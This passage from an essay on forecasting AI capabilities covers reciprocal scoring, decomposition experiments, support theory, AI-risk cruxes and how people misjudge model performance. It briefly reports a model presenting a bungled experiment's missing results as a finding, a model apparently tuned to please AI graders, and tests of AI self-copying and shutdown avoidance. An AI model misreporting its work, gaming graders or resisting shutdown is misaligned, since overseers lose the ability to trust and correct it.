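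Reciprocal scoring is weak when both teams share a bias. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. Suppose one of them had privately believed 30%. Scored against a second team with the same median of 2.3%, a forecast of 30% would have had a squared error of 0.08, while a forecast of 2.3% would have had none. AI did reach the standard, so scored against the outcome, the 30% forecast had an error of 0.49 and the 2.3% forecast one of 0.95. Weights from reciprocal scores would therefore have favoured forecasters near the median, even though they were more wrong about AI.

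Reciprocal scoring among AI optimists would reward optimism, so teams should include people with different views. Organisers should also check the reciprocal scores against forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions that have real answers.

### The dispute over the expert panel's wording

Predictions of other people's opinions are also easy to misreport. In one of its first surveys, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave members descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. It asked what percentage of the panel would say, in December 2030, that each description best matched reality. The Forecasting Research Institute originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, although the question had asked for a share of the panel.

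*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), by Yarrow Bouchard, objected that these figures weren't probabilities. The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, then separated three questions that the report had mixed up:

1. How likely is rapid progress?
2. How likely is it that most panelists will choose "rapid"?
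3. What share of panelists will choose "rapid"?

The panel answered the third question, but a footnote described something like the second, and the main text presented the panel's answer as if it were to the first.

An example close to titotal's shows how far an expert's own probability can be from the share of the panel they expect to choose "rapid". Suppose an expert sees a 23% chance of rapid progress and expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% = 35%. Conversely, an expert with the same view of the panel who answered 23% would believe that rapid progress had only about a 5% chance. The expected share of 35% is the best answer under squared error, which the panel uses, but under absolute error the best answer would be the more likely outcome, 20%.

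Probably few respondents made this calculation. The question ran to three and a half pages, most of it describing the scenarios, and one superforecaster on the panel said he had misread it. The 23% therefore probably combines answers from people who understood the question differently.

The institute corrected its report, which now gives the result as the share of panelists that the average expert expects to choose "rapid". It defended the question, arguing that a forecast of the panel's 2030 vote can be scored objectively, unlike a forecast of "rapid progress". Ezra Karger, who helped to develop reciprocal scoring and works on the panel, added that the question can get useful information even from someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens, because it asks about that person's peers. He also said that the error had little effect on the report's main findings. That seems fair, since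 this was one of 18 questions, although titotal notes that it was among the few about AI progress as a whole.

The panel's version also lacks the main advantage of reciprocal scoring, which is fast feedback. Karger and colleagues wanted feedback within days, but these forecasters will have to wait until 2030 and will then learn only what the panel thinks.

Bouchard also raised a problem that no change to the reporting can fix. Even the slow scenario had AI doing standard household and factory tasks by 2030, which Bouchard considers extremely unlikely. If many experts agree, the three scenarios may have anchored them on faster progress than they would have forecast unprompted.

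titotal's remedy is to ask experts directly how likely each scenario is, and then to ask how they expect the panel to vote. Organisers could score the second answer and publish the first as the experts' opinion.

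## Breaking a forecast into parts

In decomposition, organisers split the quantity or event into parts, ask an expert to estimate each part rather than the whole, and combine the answers. This can work even for a task nobody has tried, if it consists of familiar steps in a new arrangement. A telephone company got an accurate forecast this way for equipment that its operators had never used.

### Project Ernestine

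The telephone company NYNEX was considering new workstations for the operators who answered when a customer dialled 0. It estimated that cutting one second from the average call would save $3 million a year. The new workstation filled the screen 0.88 seconds sooner than the old one, and 10 of the 15 kinds of call in the study needed fewer keystrokes on it. Subtracting those 0.88 seconds, and 0.28 seconds for each keystroke saved, gives an estimate that calls would be 18.6% shorter, which would save $12.2 million a year.

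In *Project Ernestine*, Gray, John and Atwood (1993) made a more detailed forecast. They split each kind of call into very small steps, such as hearing the beep that announces a call, moving the eyes or pressing a key. They filmed experienced operators handling scripted calls on the old workstation and timed the steps they could see. For the other steps, they used times from published experiments, such as 0.18 seconds to move the eyes to a known place on the screen. To model the new workstation, they kept the conversations and pauses and changed only the steps that differed in the manufacturer's specifications.

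Operators do several things at once, so adding up the time for every step overestimates the length of a call. The steps in one sample call added up to almost 18 seconds, but the call took 13. Gray and colleagues therefore drew a chart for each call showing which steps had to wait for which others. The critical path is the chain of dependent steps that takes the longest, and the call lasts as long as that chain. Speeding up a step shortens the call only if the step is on the critical path.

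Operators pressed many of the keys while they were talking or listening, so removing those keystrokes saved no time. For calling-card calls, the new procedure removed two keystrokes from the beginning and added one at the end, where it lengthened the call. The new workstation also took 0.57 seconds longer to show the first line of information. Operators needed that line before they could greet the customer, so every call started late.

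The model predicted that the average call would take 0.63 seconds longer on the new workstation. Meanwhile, NYNEX ran a four-month trial with real customers and 24 operators using each type of workstation. After the first month, once the operators were used to the new equipment, calls took 0.65 seconds longer on it, which would have cost almost $2 million a year. The researchers had built their model without seeing the trial data or watching anyone use the new workstation.

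The close match was partly luck. The predicted length was more than 20% off for 8 of the 15 kinds of call, but these errors largely cancelled in the average. The model also underestimated call times by about 4% on both workstations, and this error disappeared when the researchers subtracted one time from the other. This is a good reason to forecast the difference between two similar cases, such as people working with and without AI, using the same model for both.

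NYNEX's simple estimate also broke the forecast into parts. Its figures for display time and keystrokes were reasonable, but it got the direction of the change wrong because it added up savings on steps that didn't determine the length of a call. Forecasters can easily make the same mistake about AI coding tools, since writing code faster shortens a project only if someone was waiting for the code.

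The detailed model worked because its steps had known times, its charts combined them correctly, and the work it described was skilled and repetitive, with few errors. It was less accurate in the first month of the trial, when operators were still learning. Calls took 7.1% longer on the new workstation that month, while the model had predicted 4.2%. Hinds's mobile phone experiment suggests that listing steps is much less useful without good times for them.

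### When splitting reduces the error

Suppose we want to forecast how many code changes AI will write at a company next year. We could guess directly, or multiply the number of developers, the changes per developer and the share that AI writes. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(total) = log(developers) + log(changes per developer) + log(AI's share)

On a log scale, an estimate that is twice the truth and one that is half the truth are equally wrong. If the errors in the three parts are independent, the error variance of the combined forecast is the sum of the parts' error variances. Splitting the forecast therefore helps when that sum is smaller than the error variance of a direct guess.

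| | Direct guess typically off by | Each of three parts typically off by | Recombined estimate typically off by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting helps | a factor of 10 | a factor of 2 | a factor of 3.3 |
| Splitting hurts | a factor of 2 | a factor of 1.6 | a factor of 2.3 |

In the first row, an error of a factor of 2 in each part is 0.3 in base-10 logarithms, which gives a variance of 0.09. The three variances add up to 0.27, and the square root of that is 0.52, or a factor of 3.3. In the second row, each part is known better than the whole, but the recombined estimate is still worse than the direct guess. For three equally uncertain parts to beat a direct guess, the typical log error in each has to be less than 58% of the direct guess's. If the direct guess is off by a factor of 2, each part has to be within a factor of about 1.5.

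Errors in the same direction are much more harmful. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) give an example in which two parts are both 20% too high, so their product is 44% too high. If the three parts in the first row were always wrong by a factor of 2 in the same direction, the total would be off by a factor of 8, hardly better than the direct guess. This is a serious problem for AI forecasts because an expert who underrates AI will probably underrate it in every part. Splitting the question mostly helps with noise and missing information, and it can multiply a bias.

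### What the experiments found

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave 151 students questions such as how many pounds of tobacco the US produced in 1969. Half the students answered directly. The others estimated parts of the answer, such as the population, the share of people who smoked and how much each smoker used, and the researchers did the arithmetic. They measured errors as ratios, so an error of 2 means the estimate was twice or half the true value.

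In the first of three groups, the median error on the tobacco question was 103 for direct answers and 2.1 for split estimates. Splitting reduced the error much less in the other two groups, from 18 to 7.4 and from 9 to 5.7. Across all questions and groups, split estimates had the smaller median error in 11 of 13 comparisons and tied in one. On the easiest question, the number of families in the US, direct answers were already within a factor of 1.4 and splitting made almost no difference.

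MacGregor and Armstrong suspected that splitting a question into parts helps mainly with very large, uncertain numbers, for which people have little intuition. They pointed to a misprint in the 1975 paper, which gave the number of postcards entered in a radio contest as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million. Other papers repeated the figure without questioning it. MacGregor and Armstrong tested their idea by asking 280 people ten questions, six of which had answers in the millions or billions. The table lists the questions by how wrong the direct answers were.

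| Question | Typical error, direct | Typical error, split |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents per year | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest, in bushels | 46 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 34 | 1.7 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 20 | 16 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 17 | 10 |
| Bank failures in a year | 10 | 20 |
| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
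| Argentine immigrants per year | 4.9 | 47 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Splitting a question into parts improved accuracy on the five questions with the worst direct answers and reduced it on four of the other five. On the six large-number questions, splitting typically cut the error about fourfold, measured by dividing the error of the direct answer by the error of the split one. MacGregor and Armstrong report an improvement of about 20-fold, but that figure is the median difference between the two errors.

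Splitting failed on the question about Argentine immigrants because people were as unsure of each part as of the answer, and their errors in the parts weren't independent. Organisers won't know in advance how wrong direct answers will be, but they can see how much people disagree. On four questions, the 75th percentile of the direct answers was at least 100 times the 25th. Splitting helped on all four, but on only two of the other six.

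Other experiments found no benefit. Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and conquer*, asked people for best guesses and ranges for almanac quantities. Splitting the questions improved neither the accuracy of the medians nor the calibration of the ranges, whether the researchers or the participants chose the parts. People who answered directly tended to guess too low, and many true values were above their 99th percentile, whereas people who split the question tended to guess too high, and many true values were below their 1st percentile.

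The evidence on probabilities is also mixed. In *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability* (Wright, Saunders and Ayton, 1988), 36 people forecast real events. Forecasts that the researchers assembled from the participants' separate probabilities had no better calibration or resolution than direct forecasts. But in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions by estimating how likely an answer was if a related event was true and if it was false. A formula combined these estimates, and the results were more accurate than direct answers and more consistent when the students took the test again.

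The review chapter *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* recommends splitting a question only when people can estimate the parts more accurately or more confidently than the whole. It also suggests splitting the same question in several ways and combining the results. In AI forecasting, splitting is therefore better suited to quantities such as total spending on computing, where estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten. It probably adds little to forecasts of benchmark scores, which are between 0 and 100% and can usually be extrapolated from earlier scores.

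### Listing more ways raises the probability

Splitting an event into parts can also change how likely people think it is. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that some AI system will pass a difficult test this year. The organisers then ask how likely each developer is to be the first to pass it this year, and the forecaster gives 10% to OpenAI, 10% to Anthropic, 8% to Google, 4% to a Chinese company and 3% to anyone else. These add up to 35%, although they describe the same event.

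*Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) explains this pattern. It proposes that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that a more detailed description usually makes an event seem more likely. For example, people give a higher probability that someone died of "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than of "natural causes". Tversky and Koehler found the same effect among Stanford physicians who judged a hypothetical emergency patient, so knowing the field doesn't prevent it. Spelling out the alternatives to an event makes the event seem less likely.

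People also tend to give too little weight to causes that a list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people diagrams of reasons a car might not start, such as faults in the fuel or ignition system. *Fault Trees* reports that people were quite insensitive to missing branches, and that a branch seemed more important when the researchers presented it as two. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, also report that when researchers remove branches, people don't move all of the lost probability to "all other" causes.

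A forecast built from three named ways AI could cause a disaster will tend to give too little weight to a fourth that nobody named, and too much to any that is listed twice under different names.

Support theory shows that people's direct estimate for an event can differ from the total of their estimates for its parts, but it doesn't show which is closer to the truth. On the virology test, where experts' forecasts were far too late, a detailed list of ways AI could succeed might have improved them. A similar list would probably have made the forecasts for the laboratory trial worse. It is fairer to list the ways an event could happen and the ways it could fail to happen in equal detail, then compare the total with the forecaster's direct estimate. If the two differ greatly, the forecaster needs to reconsider at least one of them.

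### Multiplying steps can make it too low

Breaking a forecast into a long chain of steps usually lowers it. If a plan has ten steps and a forecaster cautiously gives each an 80% chance of success, the forecast for the whole plan is 11%. If the right figure for each step is 90%, the true chance is 35%, so a small error on each step has cut the forecast by more than two thirds.

Forecasters also tend to judge each step separately. The fifth step should be given its probability assuming the first four have succeeded, which is often much higher than its probability at the outset. A person who has completed four difficult steps has shown skill and persistence, and their plan has survived several chances to fail.

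The laboratory trial with 153 beginners had three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Multiplying the success rates for these tasks greatly underestimates the share of people who completed all three.

| | Internet only | Internet plus AI |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the three success rates | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Actual share who completed all three | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Lowest of the three success rates | 12% | 16% |

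Multiplying the tasks' success rates gives the share of people who complete all of them if success on one task has no bearing on success on another. That share equals the lowest rate if everyone who passes the hardest task also passes the others. The actual shares were in between, because some people were generally better at laboratory work or kept at it longer. In the internet-only group, about nine people produced the virus, and five of them also completed the other two tasks. If the tasks had been unrelated, only about one of the nine would have done so.

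The trial's designers seem to have allowed for this. The success rates they assumed for the internet-only group multiply to 13%, but they expected 18.8% of the group to finish all three tasks. Multiplying the rates would have given a forecast closer to the actual 6.6%, but only because it would have partly offset their overestimates for two of the tasks.

Organisers can avoid the problem by asking about each task only among people who succeeded at the earlier ones. Instead of "What share of beginners will succeed at cloning?", they can ask "Of the beginners who succeed at cell culture, what share will also succeed at cloning?" These probabilities can be multiplied even when the tasks are related. But they are harder to estimate, because even when researchers have measured each task, they may not have published how many people passed both.

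### Conditional questions and cruxes

Conditional questions can also help people find out why they disagree. Forecasters call a question a crux if its answer would change someone's mind about a larger question. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues looked for cruxes between 11 people worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 sceptics. They defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover. The concerned group consisted of domain experts, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Participants spent eight weeks in 2023 reading, forecasting and arguing.

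The median forecast in the concerned group fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of the change came from persuasion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

To measure a crux, the researchers used three probabilities from each person, which have to fit together:

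P(catastrophe) = P(crux) × P(catastrophe if crux) + P(no crux) × P(catastrophe if no crux)

In one illustration, a concerned person gives a 20% chance that the crux happens and puts the risk of catastrophe at 6.2% if it does and 29.7% if it doesn't. Their overall risk estimate is 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. If the crux happened, it would fall to 6.2%.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities weren't strong cruxes, though people often argue about them.

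The formula helps explain why good cruxes are hard to find. If both people give a crux the same probability, and the concerned person would remain the more worried of the two either way, their expected gap stays the same, because each person's two conditional forecasts average out to their current one. To narrow the expected gap, they must also disagree about how likely the crux is.

Suppose the concerned person gives the crux an 80% chance and puts the risk at 23% if it happens and 8% if it doesn't, for a total of 20%. The sceptic gives the crux a 20% chance, with risks of 4.2% and 0.2%, for a total of 1%. The 19-point gap between them hardly changes if the crux happens and falls to 7.8 points if it doesn't, an average of about 13 points if both results are equally likely. The study found no crux nearly that informative, which suggests that the two groups disagree mostly about what will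 happen after 2030, or about how to reason from the same facts. The sceptics tended to distrust theoretical arguments with several steps, and the concerned group gave them more weight.

The two groups gave much closer forecasts when asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, with medians of 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. The longer period and broader definition probably explain most of the change. But the survey also listed the bad outcomes separately, including deliberate extinction, accidental extinction and misuse, and support theory predicts that this raises the total. Asking half the participants for a single overall probability would have shown how much the format mattered.

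Most of the study's questions resolve in 2030, so few can be scored yet. Even then, only part of each answer can be scored. If METR reports dangerous abilities, for example, there will be no way to check the forecasts for a world without them. In the nearest thing to a test so far, the biology experts' conditional forecast of epidemic risk poorly predicted what a later panel thought.

### Estimating each step of a dangerous scenario

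Risk analysts also use decomposition to estimate how much AI adds to a particular danger, such as a cyberattack or a homemade pathogen. They divide the scenario into steps and ask experts how many people would attempt it, how likely each step is to succeed with and without AI, and how much harm would follow. They multiply the answers to estimate the expected harm with and without AI, then compare the two estimates to find the uplift from AI.

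Breaking a forecast into parts makes disagreements easier to locate. Two experts whose totals differ by a factor of ten may agree on everything except how many people would try. The breakdown also lets analysts replace a guess with a measurement whenever someone tests a step.

Multiplying uplift across steps can be misleading. In the laboratory trial, AI changed the success rate by a factor of 1.25 in cell culture, 0.89 in cloning and 1.5 in virus production. The product, about 1.7, suggests that AI would raise the share of people who completed all three tasks by about 70%. The observed share was slightly lower with AI, although the trial was too small to rule out a 70% gain.

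Small biases shared across steps also compound quickly. If AI improves the chance of success by 10% at each of five steps, the total improvement is about 1.6-fold. Experts who estimate 30% per step would forecast a 3.7-fold improvement.

The order in which analysts combine the experts' answers matters as well. Suppose three experts estimate two steps, and each expert's second figure already assumes that the first step has succeeded:

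| | First step | Second step | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Expert 2 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Expert 3 | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Median | 50% | 50% | 9% |

Multiplying the medians for the two steps gives 25%, but two of the three experts think the chance is 9%. Analysts should calculate each expert's overall probability first, then combine the results. They should also ask the experts for a direct forecast of the whole scenario, preferably before showing them the steps, and compare it with the calculated one.

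Nobody can score a complete risk model of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. If the model gives a 1% chance, even a decade without the catastrophe is weak evidence that the estimate was right. The individual steps in the model are easier to check. Trials can measure how many beginners complete a laboratory task, and security researchers can test whether an AI system finds a particular kind of software flaw. The number of people who would attempt an attack is much harder to measure, so analysts still depend on expert judgment for that step.

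## Inferring performance on a new task from performance on others

People often forecast how a model will do on a new task by trying it on another task first. A business owner who has seen a chatbot summarise meeting notes well may decide to let it answer customers' emails too. This works only if the model's performance on the two tasks is related in the way the owner expects.

### How one answer changes expectations about another

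Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people make this inference. They took questions from 79 tasks in two benchmarks and recruited respondents through the survey site Prolific. Each respondent estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments.

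With randomly paired questions, most people didn't revise their estimate, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change people's minds. Given one pair that had changed people's minds and one that hadn't, BERT correctly identified the first 81% of the time (an AUC of 0.81), compared with 50% for guessing.

BERT's predictions suggest that a model's wrong answers change people's minds about how it will do on other questions more often than its right answers do (46% of the time against 32%). For example, people are more likely to change their estimate of how a model will do on a complex chemistry question if it gets a basic question about colour wrong than if it gets it right.

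### Why a better model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues illustrate the danger with two imaginary models. Model A can do arithmetic and nothing else. Model B can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not the easier single-variable kind. A user works out that A is good only for arithmetic, but concludes from B's successes that it can do any mathematics. If there are 100 questions of each kind, the results are:

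| | Questions the user gives it | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 (arithmetic) | 100 | 0 |
| Model B | 300 (all three kinds) | 200 | 100 |

B is at least as good as A on every question, yet its error rate in use is 33% and A's is zero. If a right answer is worth 1 to the user and a wrong one is worth −c, A is worth 100 and B is worth 200 − 100c. B is therefore the worse choice whenever a mistake does more harm than a right answer does good.

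The same reasoning gives a rule for when to use a model. If a right answer gains the user 1 and a wrong answer loses c, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected value of p − (1 − p) × c, which is positive when p is above c / (1 + c). The user should want more than a 50% chance of success if c is 1, and more than 99% if c is 99.

To see whether real models cause this problem, the researchers used BERT to simulate what a person would believe about each of eight models after seeing one of its answers. They then scored how well these beliefs matched each model's actual results, giving its mistakes more weight when the stakes were higher.

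| Chance of success the user requires | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.379 |

Higher scores are better. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, had the best score at 50% and the worst at 99%, while the much weaker Alpaca had the best score at 99%.

The reversal is small, though. At 99%, nearly all the weight falls on questions the model got wrong, so a score of 0.38 means the simulated users gave the model roughly a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. That figure differs by only a point or two between GPT-4 and Alpaca, and the researchers estimated each score from just 500 pairs of questions. The result is good evidence that people were overconfident about every model's mistakes, but weak evidence that they were more overconfident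 about the mistakes of better models.

The experiment is also from 2024, and people have had much more practice with chatbots since then. Vafa and colleagues expected beliefs to change and called for repeated surveys. The respondents also judged an unnamed model from a single answer, whereas real users know which model they are using and see many of its answers. More recent evidence mostly concerns the other half of the problem, whether a model's successes follow a pattern that people could learn.

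### Hard for people, hard for machines

People seem to assume that a machine will find the same questions hard or easy as they do. This is a sensible way to judge other people's ability. Students learn mathematics in much the same order, so a teacher who sees someone solve a problem in multivariable calculus can safely assume that they can multiply.

Language models don't have to follow this order. Vafa and colleagues give examples in which Llama-2 (70B) got one question right, and people therefore raised their estimate of its chance of getting another right, but it got that one wrong. It calculated an economic quantity correctly but failed at basic arithmetic. It worked out which position a footballer was playing after a series of swaps, then failed on an almost identically worded problem. It correctly identified what Hume thought morality was based on but failed to identify which of two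 short scenarios described something clearly wrong.

An old model made those mistakes, but performance is still uneven. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents succeed at about 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a model's training, 35% of those that involve launching it, and 25% of those that involve writing the code that runs a finished model. A manager who saw an agent monitor training runs reliably might well put it in charge of launching them too.

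Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, measured how much a model's results on one task reveal about similar ones. They gave models rows from 31 data tables, on subjects such as medicine and finance, and asked them to predict one column from the others, for a total of 316 tasks. For GPT-4o mini, 81% of the variation in AUC was between tasks on the same table, rather than between tables. A hospital that found the model good at predicting one fact about its patients would therefore have learned little about how well it could predict another.

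Some of the unevenness arises because some columns are hard for anyone to predict. When Ren and colleagues divided each score by that of a conventional statistical model trained on the same data, the share of variation that lay between tables rose to 53%. So models have stronger and weaker subjects, but a forecaster can see this clearly only after adjusting for how predictable each task is.

Another model's result on the same task may be a better predictor. Across the tables, a small Llama model's scores accounted for about half of the variation in GPT-4o mini's. The models in this study are old and fairly small, but the finding suggests that when a forecaster can't test the new model, it is worth checking how its predecessor or a competitor did on that exact task.

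### How this differs from misjudging beginners

The error resembles the curse of knowledge, because in both cases people use their own experience to judge someone or something that doesn't share it. But an expert usually knows which steps a beginner will find hardest and underestimates how hard they will be, whereas with a machine the expert can get the order of difficulty wrong.

Suppose a mathematician would solve problem A 90% of the time and problem B 20%, while a model would solve A 40% of the time and B 80%. If the mathematician's forecast for the model is halfway between their own chances and the model's, it will be 65% for A and 50% for B. The average forecast is 57.5%, close to the true average of 60%, so the mathematician looks almost unbiased. But the forecasts rank the problems in the wrong order, and raising or lowering both by the same amount won't fix that.

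In forecast-scoring terms, experts' forecasts for beginners suffer largely from poor calibration, while their forecasts for machines also suffer from poor resolution. GPT-6 Astra's very different results on FrontierMath Tier 4 and the Erdős conjectures show how poor that resolution can be.

Experts predicting how beginners will perform can draw on their own memories of being beginners, however poor, but they have never been language models. Measurements of beginners also stay useful for years, because next year's students will be much like this year's, whereas measurements of models are soon out of date.

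The respondents in the 2024 experiment were ordinary users of a survey site, so the error doesn't require expertise. Vafa and colleagues didn't test whether experts make this error more or less often in their own fields. Experts have a finer sense of what people find difficult, which may mislead them more, but they are also better at noticing when a model's answer is wrong.

### Equal benchmark scores and unequal work

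Forecasters can average over many tasks instead of relying on one. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. Two models with the same number should be about equally good at a new task, unless the task differs from the benchmarks in a way that favours one of them.

Epoch AI has compared the index with how well models do its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that the organisation does regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results as they would an employee's. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the test covered six models and 11 tasks. The best two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average, although GPT-6 Astra was ahead on the index.

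In November, Hong (2026) reported on newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Claude Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on the index, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, and GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with it. But on Epoch AI's own tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable 5.2. None of the six models tested met the standard expected of employees.

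The index therefore predicted performance poorly both times. Models with different index scores did equally well at the work in October, and models with similar scores did very differently in November. Epoch AI graded these small tests by hand. With 11 tasks, failing one completely can lower a model's average by up to 9 points, so some of the November gap could be bad luck.

Such gaps are also likely because, as Hong, Burnham and Bye point out, benchmarks tend to consist of tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them. The models they tested did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on those requiring judgment. For instance, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment in which it set the limit on response length too low for the models it was testing. This left 22% of the runs without an answer, which GPT-6 Astra reported as an important finding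 about the models' abilities.

The newer version seems to have a similar weakness. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 are also tied on a rival index at comparable settings, but most users' feedback on Astra was negative. He thinks Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will reward, which may differ from what the user wanted.

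An expert who forecasts a score on such work should also be clear about what the score means. A model that meets 65% of the requirements isn't necessarily two thirds of the way to doing the job, because it may have met the easier ones. Hong, Burnham and Bye would have rejected or revised all of those results if a person had submitted them. The only task past that stage was basic chart-making. Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart at the first attempt, so they dropped the task from the test and partly automated it.

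### Rating what each task demands

An overall index hides which abilities a model has. Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, propose measuring tasks and models on the same set of scales. There are 18 of these, covering such things as reasoning, attention and knowledge of particular fields. The method has three steps:

1. A language model rates how much of each ability a question demands, from 0 to 5, using written descriptions of each level.
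2. Researchers run an AI system on many rated questions and find the level on each scale at which it succeeds about half the time. These levels make up its profile.
3. For a new question, they rate its demands in the same way, and a statistical model trained on the earlier results predicts whether the system will succeed.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this could work. It uses two scales, reasoning and attention to detail, and two tasks. Proving a short theorem demands 3.5 for reasoning and 1 for attention. Checking a long spreadsheet demands 1 for reasoning and 3 for attention. Model P has a profile of 4 for reasoning and 2 for attention, and model Q has 2.5 and 3.5.

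Suppose that success depends on the ability that is in shortest supply. For each scale, subtract the task's demand from the model's level, take the smaller of the two margins, m, and calculate:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−2m))

| | Smallest margin for P | P's chance | Smallest margin for Q | Q's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short theorem | 4 − 3.5 = 0.5 (reasoning) | 73% | 2.5 − 3.5 = −1 (reasoning) | 12% |
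| Long spreadsheet | 2 − 3 = −1 (attention) | 12% | 3.5 − 3 = 0.5 (attention) | 73% |

On a benchmark split equally between the two kinds of task, both models would score about 42%, and an index would rank them equally. In an office that mostly checks spreadsheets, Q would succeed about six times as often as P. Someone who judged by human difficulty and had seen P prove theorems would also expect it to check spreadsheets well.

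Zhou and colleagues tested their method on 15 language models and 63 tasks taken from existing benchmarks. It predicted results on individual questions better than methods that worked directly from the text, especially for tasks and benchmarks it hadn't been trained on. Microsoft Research, which took part in the work, put the method's accuracy at about 88% for GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1 model. Accuracy can be high without much forecasting skill, since always predicting success for a model that gets 80% of questions right would be correct 80% of the time.

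This approach is useful to domain experts because it draws on what they know. A virologist may be poor at guessing whether a model will solve a problem but good at judging how much specialised knowledge and how many steps of reasoning the problem takes. The forecast then combines those judgements with other people's measurements of the model on other tasks. The virologist needs no record of past forecasts, although somebody still has to test the model.

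The scales could reintroduce the error they are meant to remove, since people wrote the level descriptions and may have had human difficulty in mind. Fitting the profile to actual results only partly corrects for this. If a model can do some kinds of level-4 reasoning but not others, a single number for reasoning will average over the difference. The benchmarks in the study also consist mostly of separate questions, very unlike an employee's work or eight weeks in a laboratory. And a profile describes a model that already exists, so a forecast for 2028 would also need a guess about how each ability will grow.

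### Do models know what they can do?

A simpler approach would be to ask the model to predict its own performance. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks, then had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this. Claude models were an exception, becoming less overconfident and better at predicting which tasks they would solve from one version to the next.

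The researchers also tested whether models learn from feedback. They offered each model nine contracts in a row, paying $1 for a solved task and charging $1 for a failure. They chose tasks so that the model could solve half of them. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while a model that perfectly predicted which tasks it could solve would earn 50 cents per offer. After early failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and made almost nothing.

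Sonnet 3.5 hardly improved at telling which tasks it could solve, but it became more cautious overall, as people do after calibration feedback. Even the models that learned remained overconfident.

In a third experiment, models estimated their chances of success after each step of longer software tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident even as they learned more about the task. Similarly, the developers METR studied kept believing that AI was saving them time while they worked with it.

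These results are a year old, and the newest models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first two experiments, the researchers also turned off the models' reasoning, because otherwise a model could have solved the task in its reasoning before estimating its chances. Current models may predict their own performance better, but their predictions still shouldn't replace a trial. Ren and colleagues also found that a model's rating of its own skill at a task was a less reliable guide than the pattern of its predictions, which forecasters can examine before anyone knows the right answers. For instance, a model that gives nearly every patient the same risk probably can't do the task.

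### Predicting machine-learning experiments

Models may forecast other systems better than they forecast themselves. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested this on an everyday task for AI researchers, guessing whether an idea will improve a system before spending time and money training it.

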